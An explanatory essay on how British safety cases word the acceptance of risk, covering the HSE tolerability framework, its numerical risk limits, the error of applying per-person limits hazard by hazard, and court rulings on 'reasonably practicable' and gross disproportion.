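# "Tolerable" and "as low as reasonably practicable": how safety cases word the acceptance of risk, and how the words are read

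## What a safety case concludes

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. In Britain the operators of nuclear plants, offshore platforms, railways and military aircraft write safety cases, usually because a regulator requires them. The supporting papers can be vast, but they all support one conclusion, which engineers call the top-level claim. The usual British wording is that the remaining risks are "tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable". Roughly, a risk is "tolerable" if people will live with it for some benefit as long as somebody keeps it under control. It is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, if it cannot be reduced further at a cost the law would count as justified.

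Many writers take their definition of a safety case from Defence Standard 00-56, the safety rules that the Ministry of Defence writes into its contracts for equipment and services. The Ministry's *Safety Case* page gives the definition as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", which makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe for one application in one operating environment. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) quotes the same standard with "acceptably safe" instead of "safe".

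### Hazard, risk, residual risk, duty holder

Suppose a company stores frozen food in a warehouse that it cools with ammonia, which is a good refrigerant and a poisonous gas. The ammonia is a *hazard*, a thing that can do harm. The *risk* is the likelihood of that harm taken together with its severity: the chance, say, that a pipe joint fails while a fitter is working next to it, and the injury the fitter would suffer. The company puts in gas detectors, extractor fans and a valve that staff can close from outside the room. A joint may still fail, and a detector may still respond too late. What remains of the risk with all these measures in place is the *residual risk*. The company itself is the *duty holder*, the organisation that the law makes responsible for controlling the risk. (In defence the term is narrower. There a duty holder is a named individual.)

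An ordinary risk assessment, which takes hazards one at a time, is probably enough for a cold store. The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, explains in *RA1205 Issue 8* that an aircraft needs more than this, because a simple assessment misses how risks in a complex system add up and depend on one another. Even a cold store has a little of this dependence. If its detectors and fans share a power supply, one electrical fault disables both, and separate entries in a list of hazards would not show that.

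### Claims, arguments and evidence

*Safety cases*, the June 2026 guide for inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), divides the reasoning in a safety case into claims, evidence and arguments. Claims are assertions that the author must show to be true with appropriate confidence. ONR's example is that nuclear fuel keeps its integrity as a barrier to the release of fission products, in normal operation and in anticipated faults. Evidence is the facts, including calculations, test results, operating records and data on how people perform. Arguments are the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

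Safety case authors tend to leave out the argument. Tim Kelly, a safety engineer whose work shaped British practice, observed that they often pile up evidence and leave the reader to guess how it relates to the requirements. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* takes up his point by comparing the safety case to a trial, where a jury will not acquit just because the defence has produced a stack of exhibits; counsel has to explain what they prove. The manual adds, drawing on Charles Haddon-Cave's review of the loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft, that the operator has to prove the activity safe, whereas a defendant is presumed innocent.

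The manual includes a diagram of one such argument. The top box contains the claim that an aircraft is acceptably safe for a given operation in a given environment. Two claims sit below it: that the aircraft is safe to operate (airworthy) and that people are operating it safely. The second branch includes a claim that the aircrew are competent, which splits into three more: they hold the right qualifications, they have flown recently enough, and someone tests them periodically. The evidence for these sits underneath, such as logbooks, course certificates and the year's allocation of flying hours. Context notes attached to the boxes define the terms in them.

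In the example, the claim "All aircrew are qualified" would be false in any unit that trains people, since trainees fly. The manual therefore replaces it with the claim that all aircrew are either qualified or under instruction from qualified instructors, which a unit has some prospect of proving. A logbook alone does not prove that a pilot has flown recently, because logbooks go out of date, so the case also needs evidence that supervisors check them every month. If the year's allocation contains too few flying hours to keep the crews in practice, the claim about recent flying fails, and the claims that depend on it lose their support.

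The Authority wants authors to build the structure from the top down, by first deciding on the claim and then working out what would prove it. Authors who start from the documents they already have end up with what Kelly called an "apologetic safety case", the best argument that the available evidence allows.

### Who writes it and who reads it

The duty holder owns the safety case, but others often write it. Under the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007), since replaced by later issues of the standard, the contractor produces the case on the duty holder's behalf. ONR also accepts suppliers' work, provided the duty holder understands the result well enough to act on it. The duty holder remains legally responsible. Under ONR's 2026 guide, a safety case should also disclose any use of artificial intelligence in drafting or analysis. In civil aviation,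 the manufacturer, the maintenance organisation and the airline each make the case for their own part. The Military Aviation Authority thinks this works because commercial flying, unlike military flying, happens in a stable and well-understood setting.

ONR describes the duty holder as the "owner and prime user" of the safety case, and lists operators, maintainers, managers and engineers among the people who must be able to understand it. The regulator is an independent reviewer. Most of these people will read the argument in a safety case report, which summarises the case at one moment and refers to the evidence. The standard warning is the Nimrod aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006 with 14 service personnel. Haddon-Cave found that operators at its base, RAF Kinloss, did not know that the original safety case existed, and that only one computer terminal, at the manufacturer's site, gave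 full access to it.

### Why a goal-setting regime needs such a sentence

Safety cases began in the nuclear industry. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date their formal introduction to 1965, the year of the Nuclear Installations Act, while Habli and colleagues trace them to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) also lists the 1974 explosion at the Flixborough chemical works among the accidents that spread the idea. Offshore operators had to adopt safety cases after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in July 1988, killing 167 people; Lord Cullen's inquiry led to the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations of 1992. The railways followed after the King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham derailment of 1988. The change in defence came with Issue 3 of Defence Standard 00-56, released in January 2005. According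 to Hamilton's *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards*, it stopped mandating specific processes and asked suppliers to justify their systems by explicit argument. Safety cases were extended to high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017, and since 2024 developers of the most capable AI models have begun to use them.

This history reflects a change in the kind of rule that regulators write. A prescriptive rule specifies the solution, such as a certain type of shut-off valve on every ammonia line, and an inspector can check for the valve. Britain regulated workplaces largely in this way until 1974, industry by industry, with new rules after each accident, and the rules could not keep up with the technology. The Health and Safety at Work Act of that year, which grew out of a committee under Lord Robens, set goals instead. It requires employers to protect their workers, and anyone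 else the work may affect, "so far as is reasonably practicable", and lets employers decide how. ONR's *Technical Inspection Guide (TIG)* describes most nuclear licence conditions in the same terms.

A goal of this kind does not specify equipment, such as a valve, that an inspector can check for. The duty holder therefore has to claim that the chosen measures together meet the goal, and then defend that claim. This is the top-level claim of the safety case, and "tolerable and ALARP" sounds legal because the duty holder is restating the regulator's goal as something achieved. ONR expects nuclear operators to show through the safety case that they have discharged their duties under the 1974 Act. Some legal requirements are still prescriptive, however. The Ministry of Defence's *SMP10. Safety Requirements and Contracts* lists absolute and prescriptive legal requirements alongside those that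 call for tolerable and ALARP risk, so a good ALARP argument does not justify leaving out a valve that another rule requires.

Safety cases have spread, but it is hard to show that they have made anyone safer. Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, concede that industries adopt them because they look sensible, and agree with critics that robust evidence of their effect is lacking.

### What the sentence leaves open

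In its simplest form, a safety case concludes that "the risks from operating X are tolerable and ALARP". The Ministry of Defence says the first purpose of a safety case is to document evidence for nearly this conclusion. In the 2007 standard, it was the second-best outcome. Contractors had to reduce every risk to ALARP and also try to make it "broadly acceptable", meaning so low that a regulator would not normally press for further reduction. The standard used "tolerable" for risks they could not reduce that far.

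No test result could confirm or refute the sentence as it stands. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote argument templates for autonomous systems, make the same complaint about top claims in general, saying that "the system is adequately safe" is too vague to test directly against evidence. One of their remedies, which they call concretion, is for the author to define some part of the claim more precisely. Context statements provide these definitions, and the bare sentence needs at least five of them.

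The first concerns what X includes. For the cold store, X may or may not include the road tanker that delivers the ammonia, and the driver's hose. The Military Aviation Authority warns that even "the aircraft" is ambiguous, because aircraft in one fleet carry different modifications and weapons, some of which require extra training. The 2007 standard required the contractor to define the system, its boundaries and its operating environment in agreement with the duty holder, and it counted people and procedures as parts of the system.

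The conclusion also depends on the use, because a plant in normal running poses different risks from the same plant with its pipework open for repair. The Authority considers a single claim that covers all operations in all environments unlikely to convince anyone. A narrower claim also lets people see when a proposed new use falls outside the existing argument.

It is easier to overlook whose risk is meant. A fitter who spends every working day beside the pipes runs a far greater risk than a resident across the road, and averaging the two would hide the fitter's higher risk. The 1974 Act protects both, and the 2007 standard covered the Ministry's employees and the general public, but these rules only determine who must be somewhere in the analysis. The Authority's worked example lists four elements of the top-level claim to define (the aircraft, "acceptably safe", the operation and the environment),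 but not the people at risk. An author who followed it closely could therefore write the claim without saying whose risk is meant.

The period is not among the four either, though it changes the figure. If the chance of a fatal leak is 1 in 10,000 in any one year, it is about 3 in 1,000 over a plant life of thirty years. "The risk" could mean either figure. ONR does ask that a safety case declare any limits on its validity, including time limits, and operators normally review the whole case at least every ten years. The 2007 standard required contractors to consider the full life of the system, from concept to disposal, however short their own contract was.

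In military flying, according to the Military Aviation Authority, only the duty holder (or the contractor's accountable manager, where a contractor runs the flying) can decide what is acceptably safe, by weighing the residual risk against the reward. Those who fly and maintain the aircraft must have an effective part in developing the case, but they do not decide its conclusion. Because the Ministry of Defence both creates military risks and regulates them, it keeps its regulator organisationally separate from the people who write the argument. A nuclear operator makes its own judgement, and ONR's inspectors then judge whether the case is adequate.

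The words "the risks" are also limited in scope. The Ministry asks its projects to show that all *identified* risks are tolerable and ALARP, which leaves out any hazard that nobody thought of. The Authority's example therefore records as an assumption that the operator has found every credible hazard, and requires a justification for it elsewhere in the case.

With its context written in, the cold store's conclusion might read: "In the operating company's judgement, the identified risks to staff, delivery drivers and neighbours from the ammonia plant at this site, including deliveries and maintenance, over the ten years to the next review, are tolerable and ALARP." An engineer could start gathering evidence for that, but a neighbour could accept all the added phrases and still dispute the word "tolerable".

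## "Tolerable" risk

The neighbour would be using "tolerable" in its everyday sense. Safety engineers' sense of the word comes from a planning dispute over Sizewell B, a proposed nuclear power station. Sir Frank Layfield led the public inquiry, and in his 1986 report he asked the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator of workplace safety, to publish guidelines on the "tolerable levels of individual and social risk" from such stations. He thought public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk, and that the public had too little information to understand how nuclear regulation worked.

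In December 1987 a minister told the Commons that a discussion document would follow in the new year (Hansard, 1987). HSE published it in 1988 as *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations*. In its 1992 revision, HSE remarked that this use of "tolerable" had been new. Until then most people had regarded the size of industrial risks as a matter for experts, some of whom said openly that the public only wanted to believe there was no risk at all. In *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks*, Holmes, an HSE official giving his own view, writes that the document was needed to get past the premise that things are either safe or not safe.

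The 1992 revision took account of public comments and of a second inquiry, held by Michael Barnes QC, into a new power station at Hinkley Point. Regulators were by then applying the same approach to other industries, and HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended it to every risk covered by the 1974 Act. The approach is still central to ONR's own framework for decisions.

### Willingness, with conditions

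In the 1992 text, HSE defined tolerability as "a willingness to live with a risk so as to secure certain benefits", confident that somebody is controlling it properly. People who tolerate a risk keep it under review and reduce it further when they can. If they are prepared to take it "pretty well as it is", the risk is acceptable rather than tolerable.

In its longer 2001 definition, HSE now attributed the willingness to "society as a whole" and required confidence that the risk was worth taking as well as under control. It also stated that a tolerable risk need not be acceptable to everyone, since some people may object to taking it or to having others impose it on them.

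According to HSE, people live with such risks expecting three conditions to be met. The nature and level of the risk must be properly assessed, on the best scientific evidence or advice available, and the results used to choose the control measures. The residual risk must not be unduly high and must be as low as reasonably practicable. The risk must also be reviewed periodically, in case new knowledge or techniques have made further reduction possible.

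ALARP is therefore one of the conditions for calling a risk tolerable, so the usual top-level claim, "tolerable and ALARP", partly repeats itself. The repetition is harmless, but it encourages people to read "tolerable" as meaning only that the risk is below the upper limit. Under HSE's definition, a risk at a tenth of the limit is not tolerable if a cheap valve would halve it and nobody has fitted one. A diagram in Holmes likewise shows a risk in the middle region as tolerable only if reducing it further is impracticable or would take grossly disproportionate time, trouble and effort.

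"Negligible" and "broadly acceptable" both describe smaller risks than "tolerable" does. HSE's example of a negligible risk was lightning, which kills about one person in 10 million each year. Apart from taking a few simple precautions, nobody changes their behaviour because of it. The broadly acceptable region begins at 1 in a million a year, roughly the chance of being electrocuted at home, which HSE described as "not altogether negligible". HSE was inconsistent, though, because elsewhere in the same document it called risks in this region so insignificant that they need not claim attention.

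In 1992 HSE thought that a regulator need not ask for improvements in the broadly acceptable region, provided the low level of risk would be attained in practice. In 2001 it said that it would not usually require further risk reduction there, but that duty holders must still do whatever is reasonably practicable. Engineers can easily miss this remaining duty. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, 2018), written by consultants to the chemical industry, summarises the region as one that needs no further spending on risk reduction.

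### The three regions and their figures

HSE draws the framework as a triangle in which risk increases towards the top. The figures below are yearly chances of death for one person.

| Region | Yearly risk of death | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | The activity must change or stop, whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it |
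| Tolerable, on the conditions above | Between those limits and 1 in a million | The duty holder assesses the risk, reduces it to ALARP and reviews it |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | The regulator does not usually ask for more, but the legal duty remains |

There are narrow exceptions for risks in the unacceptable region. HSE mentions emergency services, whose crews may have to run such a risk for a short time to save life.

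HSE based the workers' limit on the risks that people in dangerous trades already ran. Faceworkers in mines, roofworkers and offshore oil workers faced a risk of death of very roughly 1 in 1,000 a year. Only fishermen and some small groups, such as helicopter pilots, divers and demolition workers, faced more. HSE concluded that 1 in 1,000 was the most that substantial groups of workers "ordinarily accepted", and set the limit there. It admitted that gaps in the statistics made the risks hard to estimate.

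HSE set the public limit at a tenth of the workers' limit. It thought it clear that the public figure should be at least that much lower, and noted that the result "as it happens" equals the average yearly risk of dying in a traffic accident. HSE justified the third figure, 1 in a million, by how little it adds to the ordinary risks of life. In 2001 it put those risks at about 1 in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime, so the third figure adds one part in ten thousand.

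This reasoning is weak because it infers what people are willing to put up with from what they do put up with. A roofworker in the 1980s who ran a 1 in 1,000 risk of death may have judged it worth the wage, or may have had no other work and no idea of the figure, and death rates cannot show which. HSE recognised that people regard the same numerical risk differently depending on the hazard and on how much choice they have, but it had no better evidence for setting a limit.

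The upper limits seldom determine whether a risk is accepted. By 1999/2000 the yearly death rate was 1 in 21,438 in construction and 1 in 14,564 in mining and quarrying, including offshore oil and gas. Almost any British employer could report a risk below 1 in 1,000, so a company's argument for accepting a risk depends almost entirely on showing that the risk is ALARP.

All of these figures are policy, though some other limits, such as those on radiation doses, are law. HSE called the figures "merely guidelines to be interpreted with commonsense" and said it might have to adapt them because of societal concerns. Stanley and colleagues confirm that no law sets the tolerability criteria, but in their experience a major chemical site that uses its own criteria usually has to show that they are at least as strict as HSE's.

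### Accidents that kill many people

The figures so far concern individual risk. Because an average would hide the higher risk to the people most exposed, assessors usually calculate the risk to a "hypothetical person" in a fixed relation to the hazard. For direct radiation from a nuclear site, this person might be a child who never leaves the nearest house.

Individual risk does not measure how many people would die in the same accident. If an explosion has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing a fitter this year, his individual risk from it is the same whether he would die alone or with a hundred others, although the second case matters more to everyone else. HSE uses "societal risk" for the chance of an accident that kills many people at once. It treats this as one part of "societal concerns", a wider category that includes unfairness to vulnerable groups and the loss of trust in those who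 were supposed to prevent the accident.

In 2001 HSE proposed one numerical criterion for societal risk, under which an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. The criterion comes from Canvey Island, on the Thames, where HSE had surveyed the danger that a cluster of industrial installations posed to people living nearby. After improvements, the estimated chance of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties fell to about 1 in 5,000 a year. Parliament discussed the survey reports, and ministers judged the remaining risk to be just tolerable. HSE derived its criterion from that judgement, using graphs of how often accidents kill at least a given number of people. It warned that the criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations, and may not suit a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

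According to Stanley and colleagues, HSE guidance of 2012 for chemical sites extended the criterion from a single point to a line by holding the product of deaths and frequency constant. Fifty deaths at 1 in 5,000 a year gives a product of 1 in 100, so the boundary is 1 in 1,000 a year for ten deaths and 1 in 10,000 a year for a hundred. The guidance also described risks above the line as "uncomfortably high", where HSE had called them "intolerable" in 2001. Stanley and colleagues suspect that HSE changed the label because its policy was not to enforce reductions in societal risk at that level, though they find that industry treats the two labels as the same.

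Societal concerns can also justify action when the average risk is very low. Between 1994 and 1999 the yearly risk of death from gas in the home, averaged over the population of Great Britain, was 1 in 1,510,000, which is in the broadly acceptable region. But some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and endangering their tenants, many of them young, so HSE responded with enforcement and publicity.

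### Ten hazards and one limit

The fitter at the cold store could die in a leak from a pipe joint. He could also die if a pressure vessel burst or a delivery hose came loose, in a fall from the plant-room roof, by electrocution, under a forklift truck or collapsing racking, in a fire in the insulated wall panels, behind a reversing lorry, or locked in a freezer. Suppose that each of these ten hazards has a 1 in 2,000 chance of killing him in a year. (That is far too high for a real cold store, but it keeps the sum easy.)

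An assessor compares each of the fitter's ten hazards separately with the workers' limit of 1 in 1,000 a year. Each carries a risk of 1 in 2,000, half the limit. If nothing more is reasonably practicable for any of them, the assessor can write "tolerable and ALARP" ten times, and each entry is correct for that hazard alone. But the fitter's total risk is about 1 in 200 a year, five times the limit, which puts his job as a whole in the unacceptable region.

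The mistake is to apply a limit on a person's total risk to each hazard separately. This is serious because the upper limit is the only place in the framework where cost is normally no defence. Above it, the company must change the work or stop it. Below it, the company may argue that further precautions cost too much, and dividing the risk into ten has let it make that argument even though the total is above the limit. The dividing also has no natural stopping point, since the leak could become three risks, from corrosion, a bad weld and a loose bolt, each with its own entry and a comfortable margin. The same mistake occurs at the lower boundary, where ten risks of 1 in 2 million are each broadly acceptable but add up to 1 in 200,000, which is in the middle region.

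Stanley and colleagues discuss this problem in layer of protection analysis, a method that estimates how often one accident scenario would get past all the safeguards and compares the answer with a target. One scenario is never a person's whole risk, so the industry usually makes the target ten times stricter, assuming that about ten similar accidents could happen on the site. The workers' limit becomes 1 in 10,000 for each scenario, and all ten of the fitter's hazards exceed it. For an existing site, Stanley and colleagues would aim for a stricter target of 1 in 100,000, the middle of the tolerable region. They concede that the factor of ten is a rule of thumb and often inappropriate. On a site with thirty hazards, each at 1 in 10,000, the total would still be three times the workers' overall limit.

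They also describe errors that make targets too strict. Some companies reason that if a risk of 1 in 100,000 is tolerable for one person, the target must be 1 in a million when ten people are exposed, although an individual's risk does not depend on who else is in danger. Others try to plot individual risk on a company risk matrix, a grid of severity against frequency. It does not fit there because its severity is always one death.

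Even a correct calculation can mislead readers about who is most at risk. In one example, an accident would kill six operators and four maintenance technicians, but each technician is at greater risk because there are only eight of them, while thirty operators share the shifts. If the accident happens once in 10,000 years, an operator's yearly risk from it is 6/30 of 1 in 10,000, or 1 in 50,000, and a technician's is 4/8 of 1 in 10,000, or 1 in 20,000.

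They report that, as a result, similar plants with similar hazards sometimes use targets that are orders of magnitude apart, so some processes have too little protection and others have expensive systems they do not need. They base this on their own consulting experience and do not count how many assessments went wrong, but they also cite HSE research which found that companies generally justify these targets poorly.

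HSE foresaw that companies might split a risk to meet its criteria. For example, a company could regularly dismiss and replace the workers in a dangerous job, so that no one person faced much risk. HSE prevents this by using the hypothetical person, whose exposure the assessor fixes in advance, whoever does the job. For accidents with 50 or more deaths, HSE applies the criterion to a "single major industrial activity", and gives the example of all the chemical units that one company controls in one location, so a company cannot meet the criterion by assessing each tank separately.

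The framework nevertheless splits risk by plant, because HSE set the public limit of 1 in 10,000 for the risk from any one large plant. A resident near two such plants, each imposing a risk of 1 in 15,000, bears a total risk of 1 in 7,500 even though both operators are within the limit. Stanley and colleagues define individual risk more broadly, as everything a person faces at work and at home, but no single operator could manage that total.

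Nuclear power raised the same difficulty on a national scale. In 1988 HSE suggested that one considerable accident in 10,000 years would be just tolerable from a whole programme of modern reactors. In 1992 it still held that the risk from all the plants together mattered, and that there must be some maximum number of reactors the country could tolerate. But it found that number difficult or impossible to specify, partly because decisions on new stations are made one at a time, so it relied instead on a limit for each plant.

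### Who does the tolerating

The people at risk are often not the people who benefit. HSE's example is a dam, which endangers those living close by and supplies people further away. Its 1992 document gives two answers on who should judge such a risk. Near the beginning, HSE wrote that the final judgement was not for experts alone but for "the people who have to bear the risks". A few paragraphs later, it acknowledged that once society regulates a risk, those people no longer make the judgement themselves. Society then has to decide, HSE wrote, as it does with other large redistributions of benefits and costs, through public discussion, representative institutions and the law. HSE ended by leaving Parliament and the public to weigh the benefits of nuclear power against its risks.

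The 2001 definition follows the second answer, since it refers to "society as a whole". It gives some protection to people who bear the risk without the benefit. The upper limit expresses what HSE calls an equity-based criterion, which in Holmes's account means that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. Below that limit, a comparison of costs and benefits predominates, and the duty to reduce the risk to ALARP continues. The neighbour across the road from the cold store, who may never buy frozen food, is therefore entitled to an upper limit on the risk and to reasonable precautions, but cannot veto the risk.

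Society as a whole can reject an activity even after experts have declared its controls adequate. HSE treats the activity as unacceptable if public concern about it persists, provided that democratic processes and the regulatory system have established that concern. HSE found very few outright bans of this kind in workplace law. One forbids employers to use people under 18 for certain work with lead. HSE observed that regulators can usually allay the concern by tightening the rules.

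HSE published the 2001 document to explain its own decisions, and told companies that they could copy the approach if they allowed for the difference in context. But a refrigeration company that writes "tolerable" in a safety case is making a claim about society's willingness to live with the risk, which it cannot measure. It can show that its figures are within the limits, that it has met the conditions, and that regulators and ministers have treated similar risks as tolerable. It can only infer from this that society is willing to live with the risk, and the neighbour can fairly object that he was not consulted.

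The UK Government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) recommended that ministers, rather than individual regulators, define the national standard for tolerable risk. In its response to the review (2026), the government promised an independent panel of experts to examine how regulators and industry interpret the framework, whereas Layfield had asked for a document through which the public, experts and Parliament could all express an opinion.

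## "Reasonably practicable" in law

The general duties that Parliament placed on employers in 1974 use the words "reasonably practicable" but not "tolerable", so the neighbour could not take the refrigeration company to court over the word "tolerable". A company that describes its risks as ALARP is claiming to have done what the law requires, and if the claim is wrong, the company may have committed a criminal offence.

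### The duty and who has to prove it

Section 2(1) of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect the health, safety and welfare of their employees at work, such as the fitter at the cold store. Section 3(1) covers the risks that the business creates for anyone else, such as the neighbour. Both duties apply "so far as is reasonably practicable". SHP's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*, an article for safety practitioners, notes that neither the Act nor any clear case law defines "reasonably practicable".

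Both sections prescribe a result. The House of Lords, then the highest court, explained in *R v Chargot* (2008) that an employer who does not achieve the result is in breach unless he can show that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. The UK Supreme Court quotes the passage in *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011). Section 40 of the Act puts this burden on the accused. A prosecutor would therefore have to prove that the refrigeration company exposed the fitter to a risk, but not which valve or detector it should have installed. The company would then have to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more.

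The risk must be real. Lord Hope said in *Chargot* that the Act is not concerned with trivial or fanciful risks and does not aim at an environment entirely free of risk. According to ONR's 2025 guide for inspectors, *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, duty holders need to assess only risks that they can reasonably foresee and can control or influence. A foreseeable possibility of harm is enough for the duty to apply, even if nobody has been hurt.

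### Two falls of rock

The usual legal definition comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed when part of an underground roadway with no timber or lining collapsed. The cause was a "glassy slant", a hard, slippery surface that does not bind to the material next to it, in this case a fossilised tree. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required the owner to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure, and the owner could escape liability only by proving that this was not reasonably practicable. The Coal Board argued that the roadway had seemed very strong, that nothing had indicated a hidden defect, and that if it had to support this road it would have to support every road. The Court of Appeal found against the Board and rejected the claim that it had to line either every roadway or none, since some are more secure than others.

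In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, Lord Justice Asquith said that the owner has to weigh the amount of risk against the "sacrifice" needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner has a defence if he can show a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. Lord Justice Tucker, in the same case, said more mildly that the risk has to be weighed against the measures needed to eliminate it, and that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should have. Regulators have built their guidance on Asquith's version.

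Five years later, in *Marshall v Gotham* (1954), the House of Lords found for the mine owner after a similar accident. A roof fall had killed a man, and the cause was again a hidden condition in the rock, slickenside, which nobody knew how to detect before a fall. The regulations required roofs to be secure so far as was reasonably practicable. The claimant argued that the owner could have propped every roof in the mine, and that "reasonably practicable" meant no more than "practicable".

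The Lords rejected this. Lord Reid held that an owner must take a practicable precaution unless, in the whole circumstances, that would be unreasonable. He thought it would have been unreasonable here because the danger was very rare and the props would have involved considerable, though not prohibitive, trouble and expense. The props also would not have come close to complete protection, and would have given the miners a false sense of security. Only the trouble and expense belong on Asquith's scale of sacrifice. How well the props would have worked affects how much risk they would have removed, and the false sense of security is a possible new danger.

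Lord Keith went further and doubted Asquith's test of weighing risk against sacrifice. He knew of no general test that could safely measure this duty, and he could not accept, "as at present advised", that the proportion between the two was enough on its own. *Marshall* also addressed hindsight. Lord Oaksey agreed with a judge in the court below that the owner need do only what appears necessary on the best assessment available immediately before the accident.

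### The challenge in Europe

The European Commission challenged the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable" in *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-127/05). A 1989 European directive requires employers to ensure the safety and health of their workers, and allows member states to limit employers' responsibility for unforeseeable or exceptional events. The Commission argued that the phrase gave British employers a much wider excuse.

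The European Court of Justice dismissed the case on 14 June 2007 because, as McDonald explained in the *New Law Journal*, the Commission's argument was not clear enough or well enough supported by evidence. HSE's *European Court supports UK safety laws* (2007), a news release issued the same day, overstated the result by announcing that the court had "upheld" a key element of British law. The court's adviser, Advocate General Mengozzi, also recommended dismissal, but he objected to the clause in so far as it allowed employers a defence on more than technical grounds. On his view, the cost of a feasible precaution would not excuse an employer from taking it.

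Critics had concerns beyond cost. ETUI-REHS, a trade union research institute, described a case in which workers had not followed their instructions. Without asking why, the court decided that the employer had done all that was reasonably practicable, since he could not have foreseen how those particular workers would behave. The institute dismissed Britain's main arguments in the European case as red herrings. The ruling in that case left British law unchanged and did not specify how much weight cost should have.

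### Mrs Baker's hearing

Mrs Baker began work at a knitting factory in Nottinghamshire in 1971, when she was 15. Until 1989 she worked in noise that averaged about 85 decibels over the day, and she lost a little of her hearing. An official code of practice published in 1972 set a limit of 90 decibels, which is about three times the sound energy of 85 decibels. The code warned that this limit would not remove all risk for people with sensitive hearing. She sued under the Factories Act 1961, which required employers to keep workplaces safe so far as was reasonably practicable.

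The trial judge dismissed Mrs Baker's claim because employers who kept to the official limit were meeting the standards of the day. The Court of Appeal reversed his decision, holding that safety is objective and does not change with time, and that a place that damages someone's hearing is not safe. The employer therefore had to show that ear protectors were not reasonably practicable. From 1976 a British Standard had allowed employers to estimate how many of their workers a given noise level would harm, and the trial judge had found that cost was never a good reason for withholding ear protectors. The court held the employer liable from January 1978 and awarded her two-thirds of £5,000.

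In April 2011 the UK Supreme Court restored the trial judge's decision by three votes to two. Lord Mance, Lord Dyson and Lord Saville held that judges must assess safety by the general knowledge and standards of the time. Mrs Baker's workplace had been safe by those standards, so the question of what was reasonably practicable did not arise. Solicitors Journal's *Factory fit* concluded that, on the majority's reading, the statutory duty was no stricter than the ordinary law of negligence, except that the employer bears the burden of proof and may face criminal liability.

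Two larger companies, Courtaulds and Pretty Polly, had also followed the official limit but lost on one point, because by early 1983 they understood that noise below it was damaging some workers' hearing. The trial judge allowed them two years to act and held that they were in breach from the beginning of 1985. Lord Mance would have treated Courtaulds like the other employers, but the majority upheld the judge's finding. A company that knows more about a risk than its competitors may therefore have to do more to reduce it.

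### An "unjustified gloss"

In the Court of Appeal, Lady Justice Smith had said that an employer could refuse a precaution only if there was "at least a substantial disproportion" between its burdens and the risk. Lord Mance called this "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording", meaning that she had added a condition Parliament had not written. The statute requires the employer to show that he did all that was reasonably practicable, and does not mention disproportion, whether substantial or gross.

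He also pointed out that she had drawn the idea from remarks in two cases older than *Marshall*. In his view, the statutory test and the ordinary duty of care rely on largely the same considerations: how serious and how likely the harm is, and whether the precautions are proportionate to it. He also worried that the Court of Appeal's approach as a whole would require any employer who knew, or should have known, of a more than minimal risk to deal with it unless the cost and trouble were prohibitive, even if responsible employers at the time saw no need to act.

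Lawyers dispute whether this passage changed the law. A judge's statement binds later courts only if the decision depended on it. Lord Mance had already decided that the workplace was safe, so he said that the correctness of the Court of Appeal's approach to reasonable practicability "does not strictly arise".

He also lacked clear majority support on the point. Lord Dyson expressly adopted the two paragraphs before the remark about a gloss, but not the remark itself. He also accepted *Edwards* as the "classic exposition" of the test, although the words he quoted from it were Tucker's, which do not mention gross disproportion. Lord Saville agreed with both of them in a single paragraph, without discussing the test. In dissent, Lord Kerr held that the employer must establish a gross disproportion, and Lord Clarke relied on his reasoning. So one judge plainly rejected the weighted test, two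 dissenting judges accepted it, and the positions of the other two are open to argument.

People who want the test changed tend to cite the remark more confidently. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, writes that "the Court said" gross disproportion was an unjustified gloss, although the sentence he quotes contains the words "in my view". His law firm, Burges Salmon, had asked the government's nuclear review to replace gross disproportion with a test of proportionality, which the review later recommended. Regulators rely on the older case. ONR says its test is an interpretation based on "long-established case law" from *Edwards* and later rulings.

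The regulators probably have the better account of the current law, since a remark that was unnecessary to the decision, about a statute that the 1974 Act has largely replaced, is a weak basis for abandoning a test used for decades. But the basis of that test is not very strong either. *Edwards* was also decided under an older Act, its judges expressed the test in different ways, and Lord Keith had doubts about it as early as 1954. Mrs Baker's case was a poor one for settling the matter because ear protectors were so cheap that an employer who had to justify withholding them could hardly have relied on cost under either version of the test.

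The choice of test matters for precautions in a middle range of cost. Suppose an extra shut-off valve at the cold store would cost £30,000, and the company values the injuries the valve would prevent at £20,000. Under a simple comparison of cost and benefit, the company could leave the valve out. Under gross disproportion, it would normally have to fit the valve, because £30,000 is not far above £20,000. On Lord Mance's reading, the company would still have to prove that leaving the valve out was reasonable, but not that the cost was grossly disproportionate. Under all three tests, the company would have to fit the valve if it cost £500 and could refuse if it cost £2 million.

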